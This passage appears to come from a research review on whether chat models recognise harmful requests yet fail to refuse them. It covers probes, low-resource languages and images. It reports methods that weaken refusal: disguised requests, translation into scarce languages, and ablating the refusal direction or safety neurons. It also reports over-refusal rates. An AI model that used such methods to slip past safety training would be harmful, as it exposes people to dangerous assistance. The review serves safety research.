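In some failures the model may never assess the harmful material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, on each of 1,357 harmful texts. They generated the texts with a language model that lacked the usual safety restrictions, and kept only those that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged.

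For each text, Llama 3 8B produced harmful output in an average of 0.2 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Translation led to harmful output most often, in 51% of cases across all the models.

Some people would not call these failures, since a journalist or content moderator may have good reason to want a hateful text translated, and a faithful translation will be about as hateful as the original. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down some harmful material. The results are useful either way, because the same model can be told to assess the text or just given the task.

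In a follow-up experiment, six models were asked to translate 94 hateful texts under three instructions. One only asked for a translation, another told the model to check the text for safety first, and a third told it not to check. People judged the outputs. When told to check first, five of the models gave harmful responses less than 5% of the time. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, translated every text when only asked for a translation, and 27.7% of them when told to check first.

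Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful from harmless content but don't always use this ability. The instruction not to check made little difference to most models, which supports this conclusion because it is what one would expect if they weren't checking anyway. But GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose by 23 percentage points when it was told not to check, so it had probably been assessing some texts by default.

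Without internal readings, though, the experiment can't distinguish inactive recognition from an execution failure. The models' hidden states may have represented the texts as harmful all along, and the instruction may only have made refusal an acceptable response to a translation task. The models' safety verdicts matched their actions in more than 93.5% of cases, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that has just written that a text is harmful will probably act consistently with that verdict. Applying a probe to the ordinary translation runs could distinguish the two explanations.

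All 94 texts were hateful, so the experiment also doesn't show how many harmless texts the models would have refused to translate after a safety check. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* how misleading it can be to leave out harmless requests. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, both in plain text and in a disguised form. The table shows how many requests two of the models refused.

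| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Llama's refusals of disguised requests no longer depended on whether the requests were harmful, while Qwen's still largely did. A test with only harmful requests would not reveal this difference and would rate both models as very safe. The models could usually restate the disguised requests correctly, so Llama wasn't simply failing to read them.

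Llama may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have kept the distinction and still refused everything in that form. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which by fitting a harm direction on the plain requests and applying it to the disguised ones. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the models still encoded the distinction but did not use it.

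The researchers later withdrew this result. The disguised requests were versions of the same 200 requests used to fit the direction, and a disguised request can have a hidden state close to that of its plain original. The probe could therefore succeed by matching each request to its original, without detecting harm. When they fitted the direction on some requests and tested it on others, AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below the same models' scores on new plain requests.

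The corrected numbers suggest that the disguise damages the harm signal, but Zhang and colleagues leave the question open because they had only 100 requests of each kind. Their mistake is easy to repeat. A study that tests whether a signal survives rewording must keep every version of its test requests out of the data used to fit the probe. Liu and colleagues report a drop of only 6%, which is good evidence of survival only if their test met this condition.

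### Naming a harm and assisting with it

Researchers can also study the gap between recognition and refusal without looking inside a model, by comparing its responses to questions about a harm with its responses to requests for help causing that harm. For *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven areas and two prompts for each scenario. One prompt asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, and the other asked it to help commit the harm. Five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters answered each prompt three times.

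A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a gap when a tested model's answers on the same scenario received at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for harmful guidance. With five models and 20 scenarios, each area has 100 model-scenario pairs.

| Area | Requests for help that received substantive guidance | Pairs in which the model named the harm and also assisted |
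|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The last column divides by all 100 pairs, whereas the rate aR from the decomposition divides only by those in which the model named the harm. Each percentage is therefore a minimum for aR. If the models had named the harm in only 40 of the trafficking pairs, for example, the 4 pairs with assistance would be 10% of the recognised cases. Bugaud's statement that models almost never assist with trafficking once they recognise it is plausible, but the 4% alone doesn't establish it.

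The gap also closely follows the rate of assistance, so the areas probably differ less in how well the models identify harm than in how readily they help. Bugaud notes that the areas with the least assistance have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, at least in the United States, while scientific fraud and surveillance mostly do not. The models may have seen more refusals about clearly criminal subjects in training. Some surveillance is also legal, and developers may not have intended their models to refuse all of it. If they didn't, calling that assistance an execution failure wrongly assumes that the models were trained to refuse.

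The exact percentages may be unreliable. The main judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five models tested. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed closely with it on a sample of 140 answers, but no person checked the scores. The models also ran at reduced numerical precision.

Bugaud repeated the test with five closed models through a commercial coding tool, whose own filters may have blocked some requests. Average assistance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, and was again highest for scientific fraud and surveillance. In the open models, the gap between knowledge and action consisted of naming a harm and then helping with it. Bugaud says that this gap reappears strongly in the closed models, but the Claude results do not show it. Claude Opus sometimes discussed a harm in detail but almost never assisted with it, which is the intended behaviour.

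A model's stated judgement is also different evidence from a reading of its internal activity. Bugaud's models named the harm in one conversation and assisted in another. Only the first prompt indicated that there was a harm to identify, so a model could name it there and still fail to recognise it in the second conversation. The phone agents described earlier fit this pattern, since their safety-related activity was weaker during a task than during judgement. The surveillance scenarios with a gap between judgement and behaviour could therefore reflect recognition failures, execution failures or both.

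A model's stated judgement of a request can also disagree with a probe's reading, and either can be the more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that when a badly trained probe was wrong, models asked directly about the request were usually right. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, probes outperformed the models' own judgements in all six models compared. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. To find out what a model represented internally when it complied, researchers need a reading from that same run, using a probe they have already tested on hard negatives.

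### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their tendency to refuse can also disappear between those steps and the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked this with a linear probe that predicts refusal from the hidden state at each token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted tendency to refuse stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling a small share of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, made the models refuse far more often. This suggests that these heads were suppressing refusals.

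The probe predicted refusal, so its drop shows that the model lost the refusal signal, but not whether it also lost the harm signal. If a harm probe stayed high through the same tokens, these would be execution failures. If it also fell, the model would have stopped representing the request as harmful by the time it answered.

A model's own reasoning could also lead it to abandon a refusal much earlier. The arguments that Reblitz-Richardson inserted into GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning had a similar effect. In such a case, the refusal score would probably fall during the reasoning and not just at the end. Reading both probes at every step would show which pattern a given model follows, and the two patterns would call for different training.

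The effect of reasoning is hard to judge from behaviour alone. In Bugaud's tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 32B assisted with 50.5% of harmful requests, compared with 39.8% for Qwen 3 32B. The models are the same size, but their developers trained them differently and Qwen 3 can also write out its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Recognition and execution by model size

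Wu and Wei showed that probe error falls as models grow, and Latif and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models mostly gave fewer unsafe answers than the smallest one. We can't tell from these results whether better recognition caused the better behaviour, because they come from different models and different requests. Testing this requires researchers to record both the probe score and the reply for the same requests, at several sizes of one model family.

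Liu and colleagues provide part of this comparison. They compared their multi-layer detector with each model's own judgement of whether a prompt was harmful, using two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The table shows average accuracy over four test collections.

| Model | Model's own judgement | Detector reading hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.1% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7% | 90.5% |
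| Qwen3 4B | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.0% | 93.7% |

The larger models were no better at stating that a prompt was harmful, and the gap between the models' judgements and the detector's grew slightly with size in both families. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and judging a prompt isn't the same as refusing it, so these results don't establish that larger models make poorer use of what they represent. The detector may also have had an advantage, because it was trained on explicit image descriptions and several of the test collections contain similar material.

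Kwon measured both refusal and probe performance in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Without an attack, all three refused at least 98% of the harmful requests, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Under attack, the models refused 3%, 5% and 24%, in order of size. Since the probes were near-perfect at every size, better recognition can hardly explain why the largest model refused more often. This hints that larger models are better at acting on the harm they recognise, at least under this kind of attack. However, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and these are so easy to separate that the probes could have missed real differences in recognition.

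None of these studies establishes how recognition and execution each change with size. An experiment to find out would use at least five chat models from one family, all with the same safety training. If developers had trained the larger models on more examples of refusals, the effect of those examples would look like an effect of size. The requests should be minimal pairs from several writers, chosen so that the smallest model refuses some of the harmful ones and the largest answers some. For each request, the researchers would record a probe score before the reply, another at its first few tokens, and whether the model gave harmful help. They would also ask the model for its judgement of the request in a separate conversation.

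The probes would need enough labels at every model size, and small models need far more than large ones. With only a few thousand labels for each model, many of the small model's failures would look like recognition failures just because its probe was poor. The researchers should set each probe's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless requests, and repeat the analysis at several such shares to check that the conclusion doesn't depend on which one they chose.

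Even with perfect probes, comparing aR between two model sizes could mislead, because the larger model recognises a different set of requests. Suppose a small model recognises 80 blatant requests out of 100 and answers 8 of them, or 10%. A larger model recognises the same 80 and answers only 4, but it also recognises 15 subtle requests and answers 7.5 of those on average. Its overall rate is 11.5 out of 95, or about 12%. Its execution looks worse, even though it answered half as many of the requests that both models recognised. The researchers should therefore also compare the models on that shared set.

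They could then divide the improvement between the two causes. In another invented example, both models answer every harmful request they fail to recognise. The small model recognises 80% of harmful requests and answers 20% of those, so its failure rate is 36%. The large one recognises 95% and answers 10% of those, so its failure rate is 14.5%. Giving the small model the large one's recognition rate would lower its failure rate to 24%, a gain of 12 percentage points. Better execution would then add the remaining 9.5. Improving execution first attributes 8 points to execution and 13.5 to recognition. The order matters because better execution helps only with requests that the model recognises. Averaging the two orders attributes 12.75 points to recognition and 8.75 to execution.

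Kwon found that when a model refused some requests and answered others, the harm-probe score predicted which it would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 on 70 requests. Some execution failures may therefore involve a harm signal too weak to trigger refusal. As a last step, researchers could test this by strengthening the harm direction on requests that a model recognised as harmful but answered, and comparing the effect with that of a random direction of equal length. If refusals returned at every model size, the signal was probably too weak. If they returned only in some models, the others would be failing later, between registering the harm and refusing.

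## Whether the harmfulness signal carries over to other languages

Chat models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages that were scarce in their training text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured this drop in 23 languages on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. The seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic and Hindi, each make up 0.1% to 1%. The six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%.

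On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They also refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The models differed widely in these languages, with Gemma refusing 70.3% of harmful requests and Qwen 28.8%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful made almost no difference to whether Qwen refused it.

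A model may give a harmful answer in Amharic because it fails to recognize that the request is harmful, which would probably call for more training in Amharic. Or it may recognize the harm but fail to refuse, which a small adjustment might fix.

The model may also understand too little of the request for either description to fit. Aziz and colleagues instructed the language model that judged the replies to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals, so a non-refusal didn't necessarily give harmful help. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in four of the low-resource languages, the three models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. They may understand more than these scores suggest, because Gemma scored 28.9% in Swahili but refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones.

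### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models refuse in the same way in every language. They used Google Translate to translate harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar sets, and harmless ones from Alpaca, into 13 other languages. They fitted a refusal direction in one language by much the same method as Arditi and colleagues, then removed it from every hidden state while the model processed requests in another language.

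Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in all 14 languages. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, usually bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in languages where the model had refused reliably. Adding a direction reduced compliance, and with the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages.

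Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma lowered its compliance in Yoruba only from about 58% to 28%, and directions fitted in Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages. If a model has hardly learned to refuse in a language, the difference between its hidden states for harmful and harmless requests in that language may contain little of the refusal signal.

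These results show that the models share a way of refusing across most of the languages tested, but not why a harmful request in some languages fails to set it off. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for one request is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to requests of its own class and b its average distance to requests of the other class. The score is close to 1 when the classes form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama, it averaged 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese.

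However, the silhouette score explains the failures poorly. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher (0.32) than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The score also depends on distances across all dimensions of the hidden state, so variation unrelated to harm can lower it even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

### A signal that falls short of the threshold

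Aziz and colleagues tested separation more directly. They extended the same dataset to 23 languages and fitted a single mean-difference direction to the pooled data from the ten high-resource languages. They scored each request's harmfulness by projecting its last hidden state onto this direction, then calculated the AUROC of these scores in each language.

AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance for the rest. In several cases it was high even though the model rarely refused. This could be because harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Suppose harmful requests score around 10 and harmless ones around 2 in English, compared with 5 and 1 in Amharic, and the model refuses requests that score above 6. AUROC would be perfect in both languages, but the model would refuse harmful requests only in English.

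The score may partly measure refusal. The researchers chose the layer at which removing the direction reduced refusals most, which is close to how others find the refusal direction. If the direction mixes harm with the tendency to refuse, lower scores in low-resource languages may partly reflect that the models refuse less in those languages.

The researchers' main practical evidence comes from an intervention that uses a small classifier trained on the hidden states of requests in high-resource languages. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it when the classifier labeled a request harmless. In a second version, they also trained the classifier on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the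 six low-resource languages.

| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 64 examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. This is a useful improvement from so few examples, but it is weaker evidence that the models represented the requests as harmful, because the classifier determines whether to refuse and the added direction forces the refusal. A classifier that had learned to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca by style or subject matter would produce the same improvement on this test.

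The remaining failures also differ between models. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly called 94% of the unrefused harmful requests harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of the unrefused harmful requests, but the model didn't refuse them even with the direction added. On Amharic requests, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful ones, but Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests despite the added direction, so a weak signal can't be the whole problem there. Perhaps Qwen has barely learned to write a refusal in Amharic, or it produces text that the judge can't recognise as one.

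### The same question with harder harmless requests

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the high AUROC depends on which harmless requests are used. They fitted logistic regression probes on English hidden states and applied them unchanged to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard test, both came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts are hard negatives, meaning that they resemble harmful ones.

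The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B and the share of harmful requests the same model refused in experiments by Aziz and colleagues, who didn't test Vietnamese or Telugu.

| Language | Resource tier | Harmful requests refused | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 89.5% | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | High | 85.1% | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | High | 85.7% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
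| Mandarin | High | 81.3% | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Arabic | Medium | 82.5% | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | Medium | 66.3% | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | Low | | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | Low | 22.9% | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | Low | 4.4% | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe's AUROC fell by 0.003 in English between the easy and hard tests. The average fall was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource languages. In Amharic, the probe did little better than guessing. Cohere's multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B showed the same pattern, with an average fall of 0.251 in the low-resource languages.

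The hard test weakens the case for execution failures. On that test, the English probe separates harmful from harmless requests less well in the languages where Qwen rarely refuses, so weak recognition is again a plausible cause. The easy test seemed to rule this out, because separation was almost as good in Amharic as in English, though Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 89.5% in English. The match between separation and refusal is only suggestive, since many things about a model get worse in languages with little training text.

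Balani and Panda fitted every probe on English, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. A model could separate harmful from harmless requests well in Amharic along a different direction, and a probe fitted on English would not detect it.

The probes may also have memorised the labels of individual requests. The English score came from cross-validation, in which a probe classifies only requests it hasn't trained on. But for the other languages, the probe trained on all 450 English requests and then classified translations of the same requests. With 3,584 dimensions, it could easily memorise each request's label. It would then succeed in French if the French translations had hidden states similar to those of the English originals, and fail in Amharic if the Amharic translations didn't, whether or not any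 of these hidden states represented harm. A similar overlap led Zhang and colleagues to withdraw a result about disguised requests.

The English score of 0.997 is suspiciously high. Tsatsos, who held out whole types of XSTest prompt, got no more than 0.931 from four other models, some of them much larger. Random cross-validation folds put closely related prompts in both the training and test sets, which would help a probe that memorises.

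The harmful requests also changed between the two tests, so the harder harmless requests don't fully explain the fall. The paper also describes both halves of XSTest as safe, but this is probably a mistake, because the counts match the benchmark's harmful and harmless halves.

Part of the conclusion by Aziz and colleagues still holds. They measured refusals on blatant requests from AdvBench and similar sets, with everyday instructions as the harmless class. A model needs only an easy distinction to behave well on that test, and its hidden states contain that distinction in low-resource languages. The models therefore fail to use information that would let them refuse many blatant requests. But the easy test can't show that this information concerns harm, so the title's term "action failures" is too strong. In the abstract, they claim only that a complete absence of harmfulness information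 can't explain many of the failures.

### Probes fitted separately in each language

*Minionese* partly addresses the limits of an English probe by fitting and testing a separate probe in each of several languages on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. For each of 385 AdvBench requests, a language model wrote a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure, and Google Translate translated both into 17 other languages. The study sorted the languages into its own four tiers. Tier 3 contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, and Tier 4 contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese.

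In Tiers 1 to 3, AUROC was at least 0.85 from early layers onwards. This includes Swahili, even though Qwen complied with 96% and Aya with 95% of the harmful requests in plain Swahili, which supports the idea that a harm signal can be present without triggering refusal. The English probe may also have done poorly in Swahili partly because the harm direction differs between the two languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC fell close to chance in late layers on all three models, so the models probably fail to recognize harmful requests in those languages.

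The paired requests are easier to tell apart than they sound. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a letter "inciting violence or harm" towards a group, and the harmless one asks for a letter encouraging peace and support. A probe could separate these by topic or tone, so an AUROC of 0.85 doesn't show that the model recognises harmful intent in Swahili.

*Minionese* also compares the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in each language with those in English, using the first principal angle, the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. This angle was 40° to 65° in Tier 1 and about 85° to 90° in Tier 4, where the directions are hardly closer to the English ones than random directions would be.

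These angles are weaker evidence than they seem. When a probe performs near chance, its direction is mostly noise, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to most others. The wide angle for Yoruba may therefore only reflect its probe's failure. Models also refuse reliably in Tier 1 languages whose directions are as much as 65° from the English one, so a wide angle doesn't by itself prevent refusal.

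When the study classified failures, it found that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weakened in most layers. In a few Tier 4 cases, the harm signal was too weak from the start. The study found no cases where the harm signal was strong but refusal was suppressed.

### Literal and culturally adapted requests

A translated AdvBench request may not resemble anything a speaker of the language would write. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) therefore built a dataset with two versions of each harmful request in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers made the literal version by correcting a machine translation, and the second by rewording the literal one to suit local usage and culture.

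The researchers took the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests in English and in each target language, and measured how much of the English direction the target direction retained:

retained share = (r_en · r_target) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en and r_target are the two mean differences. A share of 100% would mean that harmful requests move a hidden state as far along the English direction in the target language as in English. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 27.3% for literal requests and 27.7% for adapted ones. It was negative in several cases.

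The harmless requests came from different sources depending on the language, which weakens this result as evidence against a shared harm signal. The English ones came from a safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the others from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. The Twi direction therefore reflects a difference in genre as well as in harmfulness. Directions computed this way could differ between two languages even if the model represented harm identically in both.

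Cultural adaptation made little difference. Within each language, the directions from literal and adapted requests had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Some similarity is inevitable, because the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both, and some adaptations were slight. The adapted version of one Swahili request about opening a fake bank account only replaces one word for "fake" with another. The probability that a model would begin its reply with a standard refusal was also similar, averaging 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. These low figures cover only refusals that match a fixed list of phrases.

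Native speakers who read the models' replies found problems much more basic than a missing refusal, including replies that repeated themselves, copied the request or switched language. Qwen2.5 answered one Twi request in French, with an apology that the question seemed to be in Wolof, and its Amharic output often broke down into corrupted script. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask whether the model detected the harm but failed to refuse. Other replies do look like that kind of failure. For example, Mistral 7B answered a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods by offering to find a buyer.

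### Translation quality

If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, a model should not refuse it and a probe should not flag it. Most of these studies used machine translation and checked it by translating the text back into English and comparing the result with the original. The scores depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity. For Yoruba translations of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues report a similarity of 72.4 out of 100, while Aziz and colleagues report 91.8 on a larger part of the same dataset.

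Balani and Panda compared languages with similar back-translation scores. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource tier still correlated with the fall in AUROC after they adjusted for translation scores (correlation of 0.70 for Qwen, p = 0.04).

These checks could miss a translation problem particular to XSTest. If the translator uses the word for murder in the question about killing a Python process, the harmless prompt becomes nonsense or even harmful. Translating it back may still restore the English "kill" and produce a high score. Errors like this would lower AUROC on the hard test and barely change it on the easy test, which is the pattern Balani and Panda found.

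Another possible explanation is tokenisation. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 1.1 tokens in Mandarin for each word of the English original, but 5.2 in Amharic and 8.2 in Telugu, so the model has to assemble meaning from many small pieces in those two languages. When Balani and Panda adjusted for this as well, the correlation between tier and the fall in AUROC dropped to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Hindi doesn't fit this explanation either, since it needs 5.3 tokens per word but its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of training data, translation and tokenisation.

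Requests from native speakers avoid some of these problems. Aziz and colleagues also tested IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and related regional languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The intervention raised refusal rates from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% for Llama. Bad machine translation can't easily explain the low rates without the intervention, but many of the requests involve milder harms such as misinformation, which the models might answer in English too. The harmless requests used to test the classifier on this dataset still came from Alpaca, so the objection about hard negatives still applies.

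### Model size

Only Wang and colleagues deliberately included models of several sizes. Removing the English refusal direction increased compliance in every model they tested, including Qwen2.5 14B, which had refused reliably in many languages. This suggests that the tendency for languages to share a refusal direction isn't limited to one model size, but it doesn't show whether larger models recognise harm better in low-resource languages.

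The other four studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Oppong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. Gemma's much higher refusal rate in low-resource languages isn't evidence that size matters, because Gemma has only slightly more parameters than Qwen or Llama and its developer trained it differently. To find out whether the gap between English and Amharic narrows as models grow, researchers would have to run the multi-size experiment from the previous section in both languages, with hard negatives from native speakers and probes fitted in each language.

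## Harm recognition in images and audio

Many chat models now accept images or audio as well as text, although much of their refusal training used written requests. A request in Amharic still reaches the model as tokens from its vocabulary, but a photograph contains no such tokens, so the model has to turn it into vectors that its language layers can process.

### How a picture or recording reaches the language layers

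Most models that take both images and text (vision-language models) process an image in three steps. An encoder, a separate network, divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. An adapter then converts these vectors to the length of the language model's hidden states. Finally, the language layers process the converted vectors alongside those for the words of the prompt, and attention carries information from the image to later text tokens. Models that accept speech work similarly, but their encoder computes vectors for short stretches of sound. In many models, developers attached the encoder to a language model they had already trained on text. They trained others, called natively multimodal models, on images and text together.

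A harmfulness signal learned from text could get lost at any of these steps. The encoder may miss the detail that makes a picture dangerous, such as the word "bleach" on a bottle. The adapter may keep that detail but produce vectors unlike the hidden states that the written word would produce, so a direction fitted on text doesn't respond to them. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, cite earlier studies that found this kind of displacement. The language layers may also combine the picture with the question too late to trigger a refusal. Even if every step works, the model may still comply, which would be an execution failure.

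Which of these problems matters depends on where the harm is.

| Location of the harm | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A street | "Which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home?" |
| The picture | A person building a weapon | "List the steps of this activity." |
| Only the combination | A bottle of bleach | "Should I drink all of this?" |

A probe that responded only to text could catch the banknote request but would miss the other two. The bleach example comes from *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), a set of 400 prompts whose danger appears only when picture and text are combined. According to the same paper, the text in most earlier tests was already unsafe and the picture only added emphasis, so a model could do well on those tests without using the pictures.

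### Harmful words and harmful pictures

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied image and text separately in ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each of 472 harmful aims under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written out as an image in three styles. They paired each condition in turn with the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral request for the steps of whatever activity the image shows. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

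The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Harmless text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
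| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 98.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Refusal depended mainly on the text. When the text was harmful, changing the image usually made little difference. When the text was harmless, a harmful picture seldom triggered refusal, and nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of these prompts. Refusing them would have been over-refusal, because the questions had nothing to do with the pictures.

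The neutral request is a better test of whether models recognise harm in an image. All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful words than when it contained a harmful picture. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much text the model can read from the image. That is plausible, but the words also state the harmful aim exactly, while a picture may only suggest it. The researchers had also chosen aims that models reliably refuse in writing, which makes refusal of the words more likely. Four models still refused about 89% or more of the harmful pictures, so they do get some information about harm from pictures.

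Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses. Adding one to harmful text raised the refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL 2B and lowered it from 79.2% to 71.8% in GLM-4.1V. The text was the same and the image was blank, so these differences can't come from recognising harm in the image.

In the Qwen3-VL models, refusals of harmful pictures with neutral text rose from 56.3% at 2 billion parameters to 89.2% at 8 billion, while over-refusal of harmless questions with harmful pictures fell from 41.6% to 25.4%. The larger model therefore wasn't just refusing more of everything. Both rates hardly changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. InternVL3.5 refused harmful pictures no more often at 14 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Refusal rates don't show whether the hidden states of larger models separate harmful pictures from harmless ones any better.

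### Do pictures and text share safety neurons?

Li and colleagues also searched for the neurons that cause refusals, where a neuron is a single number in the output of a layer's attention or inside its MLP. They used linear probes to find candidates whose values differed between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then replaced each candidate's value with its average on harmless requests. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if this reduced the model's chance of beginning with a refusal clearly more than the same change to 300 control neurons did. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they ran the search three times, each time switching off the neurons they had already found.

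A search for safety neurons using harmful text requests found 48 to 130 per model, or roughly 0.01% of the total. The same search using harmful pictures found zero to nine. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful text by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures with neutral text by 20 points. Switching off the picture neurons changed refusals of harmful text by only about one point. It raised refusals of harmful pictures in some models and lowered them in others.

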